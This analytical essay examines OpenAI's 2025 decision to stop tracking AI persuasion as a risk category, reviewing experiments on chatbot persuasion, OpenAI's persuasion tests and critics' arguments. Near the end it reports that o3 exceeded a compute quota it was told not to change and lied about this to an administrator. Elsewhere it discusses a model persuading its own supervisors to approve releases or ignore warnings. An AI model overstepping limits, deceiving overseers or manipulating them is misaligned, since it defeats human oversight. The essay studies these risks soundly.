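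One could reply to Etzioni that a model's power to persuade matters less if the model refuses to use it for bad ends. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, finding that OpenAI's recent GPT models almost never agree to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. But these requests are easy to refuse because hardly any honest customer needs that kind of help. A request for a stirring op-ed is harder to judge, and a company that refused all such requests would be refusing a lot of legitimate work.

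### Who is most exposed

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other research organisations, accused OpenAI of ignoring context. She told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. The effect on a few users can be large even when the average effect across all users is small.

OpenAI could reply that it handles harm to individuals outside the framework. It could also point out that Radsch's objection applies to the old category too, which had no separate level for children or any other group.

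But individual harms can add up to a very large one. If a chatbot had 500 million users and gravely harmed one in every 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands. Coggins and colleagues cite news reports that allege a link between chatbots and deaths, including a teenager's suicide. The reports concern particular cases, and it is unclear how much, if at all, the kind of persuasion the old tests measured contributed to the deaths.

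Her remark about authoritarian states also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's argument. OpenAI calls for solutions from society, which assumes that the government wants to protect its citizens from propaganda. Where the government is the main source of propaganda, OpenAI's own rules and tests may be most of the protection people get.

### The missing Research Category

OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion is incomplete. It stopped tracking persuasion because persuasion fails the five criteria, but that doesn't explain why it left persuasion off the list of Research Categories, since everything on that list fails them too.

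Mowshowitz complained about this at the time. He asked o3, which was then OpenAI's newest model, and its answer also recommended restoring persuasion to at least the research list. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the argument holds without it.

OpenAI says its research list is for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for those that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Persuasion seems to qualify on both counts. Even OpenAI's anonymous defender in *Fortune* thought it was hard to evaluate before release.

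Several of the safeguards that OpenAI proposes against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) depend on people. In one, a human has to approve the model's actions. In another, a human has to understand and act on warnings from a monitoring system. A persuasive model might sway these people. Coggins and colleagues raise the same concern about OpenAI's chief executive, who has the final say on releases.

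OpenAI has a decent answer to the part about safeguards. Its definition of Undermining Safeguards mentions deception and ends with "etc.", so it could also cover a model that persuades its overseers to drop their precautions without lying. On persuasion of the public, OpenAI could say that both lists require at least a connection to severe harm, and that public persuasion doesn't have one.

If that is what OpenAI meant, its logic is sound, but its conclusion depends on the factual claim that mass persuasion could not even contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI published no evidence for this claim, which would require ruling out persuasion as one of several causes of a war, for example, or of a failed vaccination campaign during an epidemic.

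OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, which would not by itself have restricted any release. It did this for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. OpenAI admitted that its account of how that harm would happen was immature, but said that the subject deserved research and might qualify for tracking later, and it could have said the same about persuasion.

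Because listing persuasion as a Research Category would have required little of OpenAI, the public lost less than the critics suggest. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the Tracked Categories, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* questions whether or when the company will measure the Research Categories. Listing persuasion there would mainly have guaranteed periodic review by the Safety Advisory Group and a route back to full tracking.

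Although the same post is hostile to OpenAI, it says that removing persuasion "seems right". It expresses some concern about models that manipulate and deceive, but much less about models that change people's views, which had been the main focus of OpenAI's tests. This suggests that OpenAI could have compromised by no longer tracking persuasive writing such as op-eds while keeping a narrower category for manipulation.

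### How much the promises were worth

Some of the best-known criticism of the 2025 framework was about safety testing rather than persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, meaning models with extra training for a particular purpose. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Goldman and Kahn report that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

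His point bears on persuasion, because a model with extra training on successful campaign messages might well persuade better than the standard version. Former staff seem to have said little in public about the removal itself. The closest is Adler's post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), published three weeks later. Adler recalls that he led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and that his team built tests for whether ChatGPT could persuade users to vote a certain way. He evidently thought this was reasonable to test.

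Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, warned of a race to the bottom. Marcus was objecting to a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause applies only to Tracked Categories, so it would have affected persuasion only if OpenAI had kept that category, and it would then have been another way to relax the rule.

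Coggins and colleagues make the most sweeping criticism, that the framework guarantees nothing. They sort its provisions by whether each one "demands," "requests" or merely "allows" action by OpenAI. By their count, it demands no evaluations, since the chief executive can bypass them. It requests some for weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It only allows them for large-scale disinformation and influence, and for fraud and targeted manipulation, so OpenAI can choose whether to test for these.

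They also reject the criteria that excluded persuasion, arguing that a harm can be severe without being measurable, net new or sudden. That is true, but OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It uses the criteria to choose which risks suit a system of tests and thresholds, and nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure. The objection is a stronger argument against leaving such risks without any comparable procedure.

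Their main finding both supports and weakens the case that the change loosened OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI's leadership can skip even the tests for biological weapons, then the framework only ever requested persuasion tests, and now it merely permits them. The leadership already had most of this discretion in 2023, when it could also act without the advisory group. But a written promise has some value even when nobody can enforce it, because outsiders can point out when a company breaks it. Critics could complain about OpenAI's missing audits only because the Beta framework had promised them. If OpenAI now releases a model without testing how well it persuades, it breaks no promise in the framework.

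## Could AI persuasion cause severe harm?

OpenAI excluded persuasion because it thought the risk failed the framework's criteria. Arguments about that decision often mix two questions. The first is how well AI persuades, which experiments can largely answer. The second is whether a swung election, or a country whose voters no longer really govern it, counts as severe harm when OpenAI measures harm in lives and money. Someone who expects AI to swing elections soon could still agree with OpenAI, because a swung election doesn't itself kill anyone. Others could consider a stolen election as bad as a bombing but agree with OpenAI because they doubt that a chatbot could steal one.

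### How well AI persuades

When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, the evidence mostly supported the decision. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state fees at American state colleges: a three-minute video of a teacher and a chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an experiment with 5,198 people, both raised support by about 13 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

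This stopped being true within months. In August 2025, three of the same researchers tested four newer models on 12,988 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that on the same immigration question, the models raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's short video. All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, beat the video.

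A short video is a fairly weak comparison, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or one of six AI models, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

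The AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The table shows how the humans compared.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
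| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each layperson's and debater's ability separately, and none of the 275 beat the AI average. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

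The "superhuman persuasion" that Altman forecast in 2023 has arrived in a limited sense, for text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test politicians, experienced salespeople or anyone the listener already trusted, and humans may do better face to face. This level of persuasion is also far below OpenAI's old Critical level.

People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least when the candidates are famous. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, 2,306 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. People who favoured the other candidate moved roughly two to four points towards the bot's candidate on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.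 The shift was about ten points when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

People who warm to a candidate often don't change their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a new voting intention. That is still a lot for a six-minute conversation. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants also knew that the bot would try to persuade them, so some were presumably wary.

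All of this concerns what people say they think, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what they do. AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

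The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. Most of the experiments measure opinions, which makes them a poor guide to whether AI can get people to act.

Older studies are less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found that results varied widely, largely because the studies' settings differed. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from the age of the models tested, since a study of a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 one.

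### Where the advantage comes from

AI's main advantage over the debaters was the amount it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

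*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reported similar results from an earlier and larger set of experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues, changing one thing at a time to see what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
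|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, added to open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training run | 1.6 |
| Information about the person's views or background | 0.4 |

Personal data added less than half a point, as the last row shows. This is surprising because much of the public fear about AI propaganda is about messages tailored to each voter, and OpenAI's own early worry was "individualized persuasion". *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no evidence that tailored messages beat a single generic one.

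The best-known evidence for tailoring has since weakened. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of their opponents had personal information about them, such as their age, gender and politics. GPT-4 with this information beat human opponents in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) concede in *Author Correction* that, with the error fixed, the difference could be chance. The experiment was small, so the corrected result doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

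Persuasive models were also less accurate. In the *Science* experiments, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the later GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Rand's explanation in Science News is that a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't, so lying in itself didn't seem to help.

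Listeners are poor at detecting made-up claims. In the contest with the debaters, people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually invented.

Facts may not always be the best tactic. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive, though it made the other three models slightly more persuasive.

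Two of the gains in the table matter for OpenAI's decision. The draft-picking method made a small open model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the original GPT-4o. If propagandists can do this themselves, OpenAI protects the public less by holding back a persuasive model. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every advantage at once would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. OpenAI could build such a model much more easily than most.

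### Fading and reach

Most of the effect wears off. In the immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the 13-point gain had shrunk to about five points after five weeks. In the *Science* experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants in the contest with the experts five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

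This is reassuring about slow changes in a country's opinions, unless people talk to the same persuasive AI week after week, which nobody has tested properly. It is less reassuring about elections, because a campaign can wait until the last few days, when its effect only has to last until the polls close.

The bigger obstacle is getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics at all. The participants in these experiments were paid to do it, and most voters don't want to argue about college fees with a stranger's chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's social networks, offering a dollar to anyone who would chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages.

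Labeling chatbots as AI looks like a weak safeguard against persuasion. In the same research, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. Distrust may limit persuasion more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

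### From an experiment to votes

Chen and colleagues provide nearly all the information needed to estimate how many votes an effect measured in an experiment would change. Suppose a group wants to win over American voters on one issue with ads that invite people to chat with a persuasive bot.

| Step | People | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| See the ad | 130 million | The group can reach about half of American adults, and Meta doesn't stop it |
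| Have a real conversation | 1.15 million | The response rate from the small trial, 73 in 8,253, holds across the country |
| Are still persuaded a month later | 57,000 | The bot works as well on these people as on paid volunteers, and leaves a five-point gain |
| Vote differently | 57,000 | Everyone who changes their mind on the issue changes their vote to match |
| Vote differently, after a discount for real life | 8,000 | The real effect is 14% of the experimental one |

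The first four rows follow the paper's estimate. The discount in the last row comes from the researchers' survey of 12 experts, whose median estimate was that 14% of an experimental effect would survive outside the experiment. The experts were thinking of video ads, which people half-watch, so the figure may be too low for a conversation that somebody chose to have. The assumption that a changed opinion means a changed vote is much too generous. The newer models would raise the totals by roughly half if their effects fade at the same rate.

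The estimated effect of AI persuasion is thousands or tens of thousands of votes across a whole country. That could decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But it would not change the result of most elections, and the other side can run its own bots. An effect of this size is certainly not enough to control a nation-state.

The total depends mostly on the second row. If a tenth of those 130 million people had the conversation, because it took place inside a chatbot they already used, the same steps would give 650,000 votes before the discount and 91,000 after it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The company that runs a popular chatbot, or anyone who secretly gained control of it, could reach its users without advertising. The persuasion would have to be subtle, since users would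 probably notice a chatbot that kept bringing up the election, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads, but their assumptions favor chatbots. They assumed that ads keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess any expert gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. At the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340–530. The true cost of chatbots is probably between that and the original estimate, but ads may well still be cheaper.

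There is much less evidence from real elections than from experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but none of the experiments discussed here measured actual votes. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. Models have become more persuasive since then, but it is still hard to get strangers to talk to them.

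### Would a swung election count?

AI persuasion could plausibly swing an election, at least a close one. Whether that harm is "severe" in OpenAI's sense depends on what the winner does. If AI persuasion puts a reckless government in power and that government starts a war, AI has contributed to the war's deaths.

This argument applies equally well to any campaign, since a good speech can also put a reckless government in power. The AI might just as easily help the more careful candidate and save lives. A safety team can't set a threshold for a harm when it doesn't know whether what it is measuring will cause or prevent that harm. This is probably the best defence of OpenAI's view on severity.

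Many people would answer that AI persuasion is dangerous because it could take decisions away from voters, whether or not it causes deaths. Stuffing a ballot box is wrong for the same reason, even if the winner governs well.

But a voter who changes their mind after a conversation still casts their own vote. If the AI gave them true and relevant reasons, it is hard to say anyone wronged them, and they may be better informed than before. The comparison with ballot-stuffing is stronger when the claims are false or the voter doesn't know who is behind the bot, and strongest if a single company or government can shift opinion on any question it chooses. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that even if both sides of a contest have equal access to the best AI, the company that built it could tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. People would still vote, but their votes would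 no longer restrain whoever controlled the AI.

The experiments don't show anything close to that degree of control. Even if it became possible, it would not count as severe harm under the 2025 framework until people died or the economy suffered.

Whether AI persuasion meets the "net new" criterion depends on who uses it. Canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, while a chatbot conversation in the 2025 trial cost about five US cents. But in the example above, the whole campaign would cost about $4.2 million at the trial's prices, and the AI would account for less than $100,000 of that. The rest would go on ads and payments to get people talking, which a campaign could have bought in 2021. For an outsider who has to recruit an audience, AI has therefore made the cheaper part of the job cheaper still. But a company that already has the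 audience gains a new power, since no company in 2021 could hold a skilled private conversation with each of its users.

As for "instantaneous or irremediable", a few years of bad government may do damage, but voters can usually remove the government at the next election. This is easier because the effects of AI persuasion fade. The exception is a winner who makes sure that the next election isn't free. Persuasion would then have caused an irreversible harm, though the winner would also have needed a lot of help from soldiers and judges.

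### Other routes to deaths and dollars

Persuasion could also reach OpenAI's thresholds without going through an election.

Fraud is the most direct route to severe harm, because its damage is already measured in dollars. Scammers need people to talk to their victims, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the supply of workers has historically limited both scams and propaganda. AI removes that limit, and it is also good at getting people to hand over money. In the researchers' last experiment, each participant could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

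AI can also persuade people of things that are bad for them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, or a person who earned money for succeeding. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded 46% of the time and humans 35%.

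Persuading someone to change a quiz answer with a pound at stake is different, though, from persuading them to transfer their pension. Swindlers who took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to reach even $200 billion. They would also have to take the money faster than banks and police could respond; otherwise, OpenAI could say that the harm had a feasible remedy. Claude's influence in the quiz weakened over repeated questions, apparently because people noticed that its advice was unreliable, while the humans' influence did not weaken. Noticing bad advice might protect some victims, but it wouldn't protect them from a swindler who gives no bad advice until the last day.

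Still, fraud on this scale breaks down into steps that each look possible, and Meta's framework already covered long-running scams.

The risk that AI could recruit people to violence is much more speculative. Researchers can't ethically test this directly, and the nearest evidence is the petition study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was best at getting people to act on opinions they already held. That is worrying because a recruiter for a violent group only needs to find people who are already angry and get a few of them to act. But the study measured acts like signing a petition, which take a minute and carry no risk, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to kill.

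Kowal and colleagues found that OpenAI's recent models almost always refuse to help recruit terrorists. The danger is more likely to come from a small open model that somebody has trained for the purpose. Even then, a handful of recruits with knives or rifles would not kill thousands of people. A recruit with a biological weapon could, but OpenAI would already be tracking the AI capability that made the weapon possible. An AI that persuaded large numbers of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic might kill more people than one that recruited terrorists, and it would not have to persuade anyone to commit violence.

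The remaining route is a model that persuades its own supervisors. Unlike a model attempting mass persuasion, it doesn't have to find an audience, because reading its output is the supervisors' job. The effect doesn't have to last either, because a single decision to approve a release or ignore a warning may be enough. The model might need to persuade only a few people. If it were also highly capable at hacking or biology, the harm could be as large as anything in the Tracked Categories.

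There is no direct evidence that a model could do this to trained staff. They are more suspicious than survey volunteers, and they can check the model's claims against records or ask a colleague. The experiments still give some reason for concern, because ordinary people were very bad at telling which of an AI's claims were false. They also suggest that, if AI persuades by overwhelming people with material, a company could reduce the risk by having its reviewers work from short answers and take their time. That would only partly help, because the AI that had to write briefly and slowly in the contest with the debaters still moved people's opinions by nearly ten points.

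## Can persuasive capability be measured before release?

OpenAI's criteria also require a capability to be measurable. An anonymous defender of the company in Fortune (2025) doubted that anyone could easily measure persuasion before release, but OpenAI had already published persuasion results for at least five models between August 2024 and February 2025. Those results give a fairly good idea of what such tests can do.

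### The GPT-4o experiments

The earliest of these tests were also the most careful, because they measured whether people changed their minds. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a comparison of articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional human writers on selected political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases.

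OpenAI preregistered the thresholds for Low and Medium risk, so it couldn't change them after seeing the data. GPT-4o's text scored just above the Medium threshold. The GPT-4o system card doesn't give the thresholds.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low for persuasion risk after surveying more than 3,800 people about which party they would hypothetically prefer. It chose people in American states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid affecting a close one. A recorded clip of GPT-4o shifted opinion 78% as much as a recorded human did, and a live conversation with it shifted opinion 65% as much as a conversation with a person.

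A week later, GPT-4o's effect was close to zero for both clips and conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the matching figures for humans, so it isn't clear whether the model's influence faded faster than a person's. At the end of the study, participants heard clips arguing the other side, to undo any influence it had on them.

GPT-4o was rated Low in the other three categories. Since a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, its persuasion rating alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

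### From people to simulations

Four months later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) used a different set of tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reused three of them on an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web and writes long reports. The company rated both models Medium for persuasion.

| Test | How it works | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People mark replies to an opinion posted on a Reddit forum, some by the model and some by humans | Beat a random human reply 80–90% of the time | Same range |
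| Political messages | People choose the more persuasive of two short social media posts by different models | Chosen over GPT-4o 47.1% of the time, before safeguards | Not reported |
| MakeMePay | The model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just been given $100 | Got a payment in 27% of conversations | 36% |
| MakeMeSay | The model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without becoming suspicious | About 20% better than GPT-4o | Won 24%, less than GPT-4o |

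None of these tests measures whether a person changed their mind. Members of the Reddit forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it, but OpenAI never showed the model's replies to the people who had written the posts. It showed them to other people, who rated their persuasiveness from 1 to 5. One of its sample posts argues that guests should take their shoes off at the door, and a rater can give a reply to that a high score without having an opinion on the question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complains in *Import AI 414* (2025) that many persuasion studies are really proxies for whether an AI can write as well as a human.

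The forum test's rating scale also limits how high a model can score. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher mark than a randomly chosen human reply, and OpenAI treated anything above 95% as clearly superhuman. But no reply can beat a human reply that got a 5, the top mark. If one human reply in ten got a 5, a perfect model would win 90% of comparisons and tie the rest, so it couldn't score above 95% even if each tie counted as half a win. OpenAI didn't report in the card how it handled ties or how often human replies got a 5. It had picked human replies that were already persuasive, so a fair number may have got one.

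GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 and deep research all scored between 80% and 90%. They may have been about equally persuasive, or the test may no longer have been able to measure the differences between them.

The political messages test can compare models with each other, but it can't show how persuasive any of them is. Two equally matched models would split the votes evenly whether both were weakly or extremely persuasive. The test did show that safeguards could work, if bluntly, because the finished version of o1 refused to write the messages and OpenAI left it out of the results for that reason.

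In MakeMePay, o1 got some money in 27% of its 1,000 conversations but took only 4% of the total on offer, or about $15 per payment. Before safeguards, it got money less often (24% of the time) but took 5% of the total, or about $21 per payment. It is therefore hard to tell whether the safeguards made o1 better or worse at getting money.

In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", and loses if GPT-4o can guess the codeword afterwards. OpenAI liked this test because a word game doesn't break OpenAI's rules, so refusals should not obscure what the model can do. The best score OpenAI reported in February 2025 was 62%, by the small model o3-mini. Deep research, which runs on an early version of the much larger o3, scored only 24%. This may be because a system trained to write long reports is clumsy at small talk. If so, the game measures conversational style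 as much as the ability to influence people.

In both games the target is GPT-4o, which has no money of its own at stake and no friends to warn it. It may fall for tricks that wouldn't work on a person and fail to respond to emotional appeals that would. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o, which makes it difficult to compare models tested at different times. In the o1 system card, OpenAI warned that the results might differ slightly from those published for o1-preview because of these updates.

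Within about six months, OpenAI had gone from experiments on people's opinions to cheaper tests that revealed less, probably partly to save time. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, the company ran two persuasion tests with human participants on a nearly finished version of o3-mini, and its automated tests on the final one. It judged that the earlier version's results still held because the later changes were small. This seems reasonable, but a company that releases models every few weeks would have to make that judgement repeatedly.

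OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after o3-mini, on 27 February 2025, and reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with its existing models (OpenAI, 2025). Both models came out under the Beta rules, so neither can have been rated High for persuasion after safeguards.

### What would have counted as High

OpenAI says that the Preparedness team used "indicators" to translate test results into possible risk levels, and that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the data and decided the rating. No score set the rating automatically. For persuasion, it is hard to see which result would have indicated High.

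None of the published tests comes close to identifying a "country-wide change agent", the Beta framework's standard for High. A model could reach the most obvious candidate, the 95% mark on the Reddit test, by writing better comments than almost everyone on a forum, and still have no effect on a country. OpenAI also called that mark superhuman, but the Beta framework placed persuasion beyond human ability at Critical, the level above High.

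The o1 system card suggests another possible standard. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that o1 did not outperform top human writers and did not reach the High threshold, which suggests that the first result explained the second. If the standard was outperforming the best humans, models may have met it since, by beating elite debaters at changing people's minds. OpenAI might well have decided that this fell short of High, since a debater typing under time pressure isn't the same as a top writer with a week to write, but the advisory group would have had to discuss it.

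The persuasion results for GPT-4o, o1 and deep research also leave out much of what OpenAI had planned in 2023, including the digital "friend", the gifts to charity and the phishing emails. None of the tests followed people for more than a week, and the only money involved was imaginary.

OpenAI acknowledged in February 2025 that the real-world risk depends not only on persuasive content but also on how someone personalises it, distributes it and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had caught using its products often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, neither of which can be detected by testing a single reply.

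The tests probably also understated the models' abilities. For deep research, OpenAI tested only the released version on the Reddit posts and the two games. It reasoned that the model didn't refuse these tasks and so was already showing its maximum capability. But a model that doesn't refuse a task can still be more persuasive if it is trained differently or if the best of several drafts is chosen. OpenAI conceded in the same system card that, for similar reasons, its results were probably lower bounds.

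### The deep research delay

OpenAI rated deep research Medium partly because it reasoned that anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. Most paying subscribers also had too few requests for such a campaign. According to *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?* (O'Sullivan, 2025), they could make 10 a month at the time, while those on the most expensive plan could make 120.

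That is a sensible point about the product, but it has little to do with the capability OpenAI was supposed to be rating, because the Beta levels did not depend on cost. Speed and price also tend to improve, and OpenAI could raise the limits at any time.

The limits would have mattered less if developers could have used deep research through OpenAI's API, which lets them build its models into their own software, because a program can send requests day and night. O'Sullivan reported that OpenAI was keeping deep research out of the API because of concerns about persuasion, and quoted the company: "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API" while it reconsidered its approach.

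There is only shaky evidence that concerns about persuasion delayed deep research's release in the API, which would be a rare case of such concerns holding up a product. In the persuasion section of the current system card, OpenAI still promises to reconsider its approach but doesn't mention the API. It seems to have reworded the passage, perhaps because the original wrongly linked persuasion to the API release. Alternatively, OpenAI may simply not have been ready to offer the model to developers.

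The restriction ended when developers got access to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. OpenAI launched o4-mini on 16 April 2025, so persuasion was no longer in the framework by the time developers could use the model for deep research.

### OpenAI's results since April 2025

The day after it dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, its first under the new framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. The group did not rate either model for persuasion.

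In a related test described in the card, OpenAI gave the models 30 requests involving extremism or propaganda, and o4-mini refused 28. The card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes deceived people strategically. In one test, a model was given 100 computing credits and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and lied about this to an administrator. These tests measured what the models would refuse to do and whether they were honest with the people in charge, but not how well they could persuade a voter or a pensioner.

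The more recent cards follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives ratings for the three Tracked Categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the section on safeguards comes directly after the one on AI self-improvement, with no persuasion section between them. Persuasion is also missing from the seven main safety findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which include hacking, attempts to get round the model's rules, and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning.

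The Astra card includes a test of emotional reliance, which OpenAI had seen in real influence operations. The test measures whether the model keeps suitable boundaries with users under 18, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that behaves well with these users by default could still be very good at making people depend on it if someone told it to.

OpenAI has published no persuasion rating since early 2025, and it doesn't appear to have published a comparable test score for any newer model. It promised to continue its research on persuasion, so it may still be running tests privately, though in 2026 it stated a preference for monitoring over tests. Over the same period, its models have gone from Medium to Critical in cybersecurity, but outsiders can't tell from its published figures whether they have also become more persuasive.

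### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new Critical Capability Level for manipulation. The company uses this term for a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

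A model reaches the level if someone could misuse its manipulative capabilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

This is vague in places, but it is more informative for a tester than "country-wide change agent". The tester should study conversations rather than single articles, and should look at what people do as well as what they believe. Google also has to identify the high-stakes settings first, which divides one question about a whole country into smaller ones that a researcher can design an experiment for, such as questions about a medical or financial decision.

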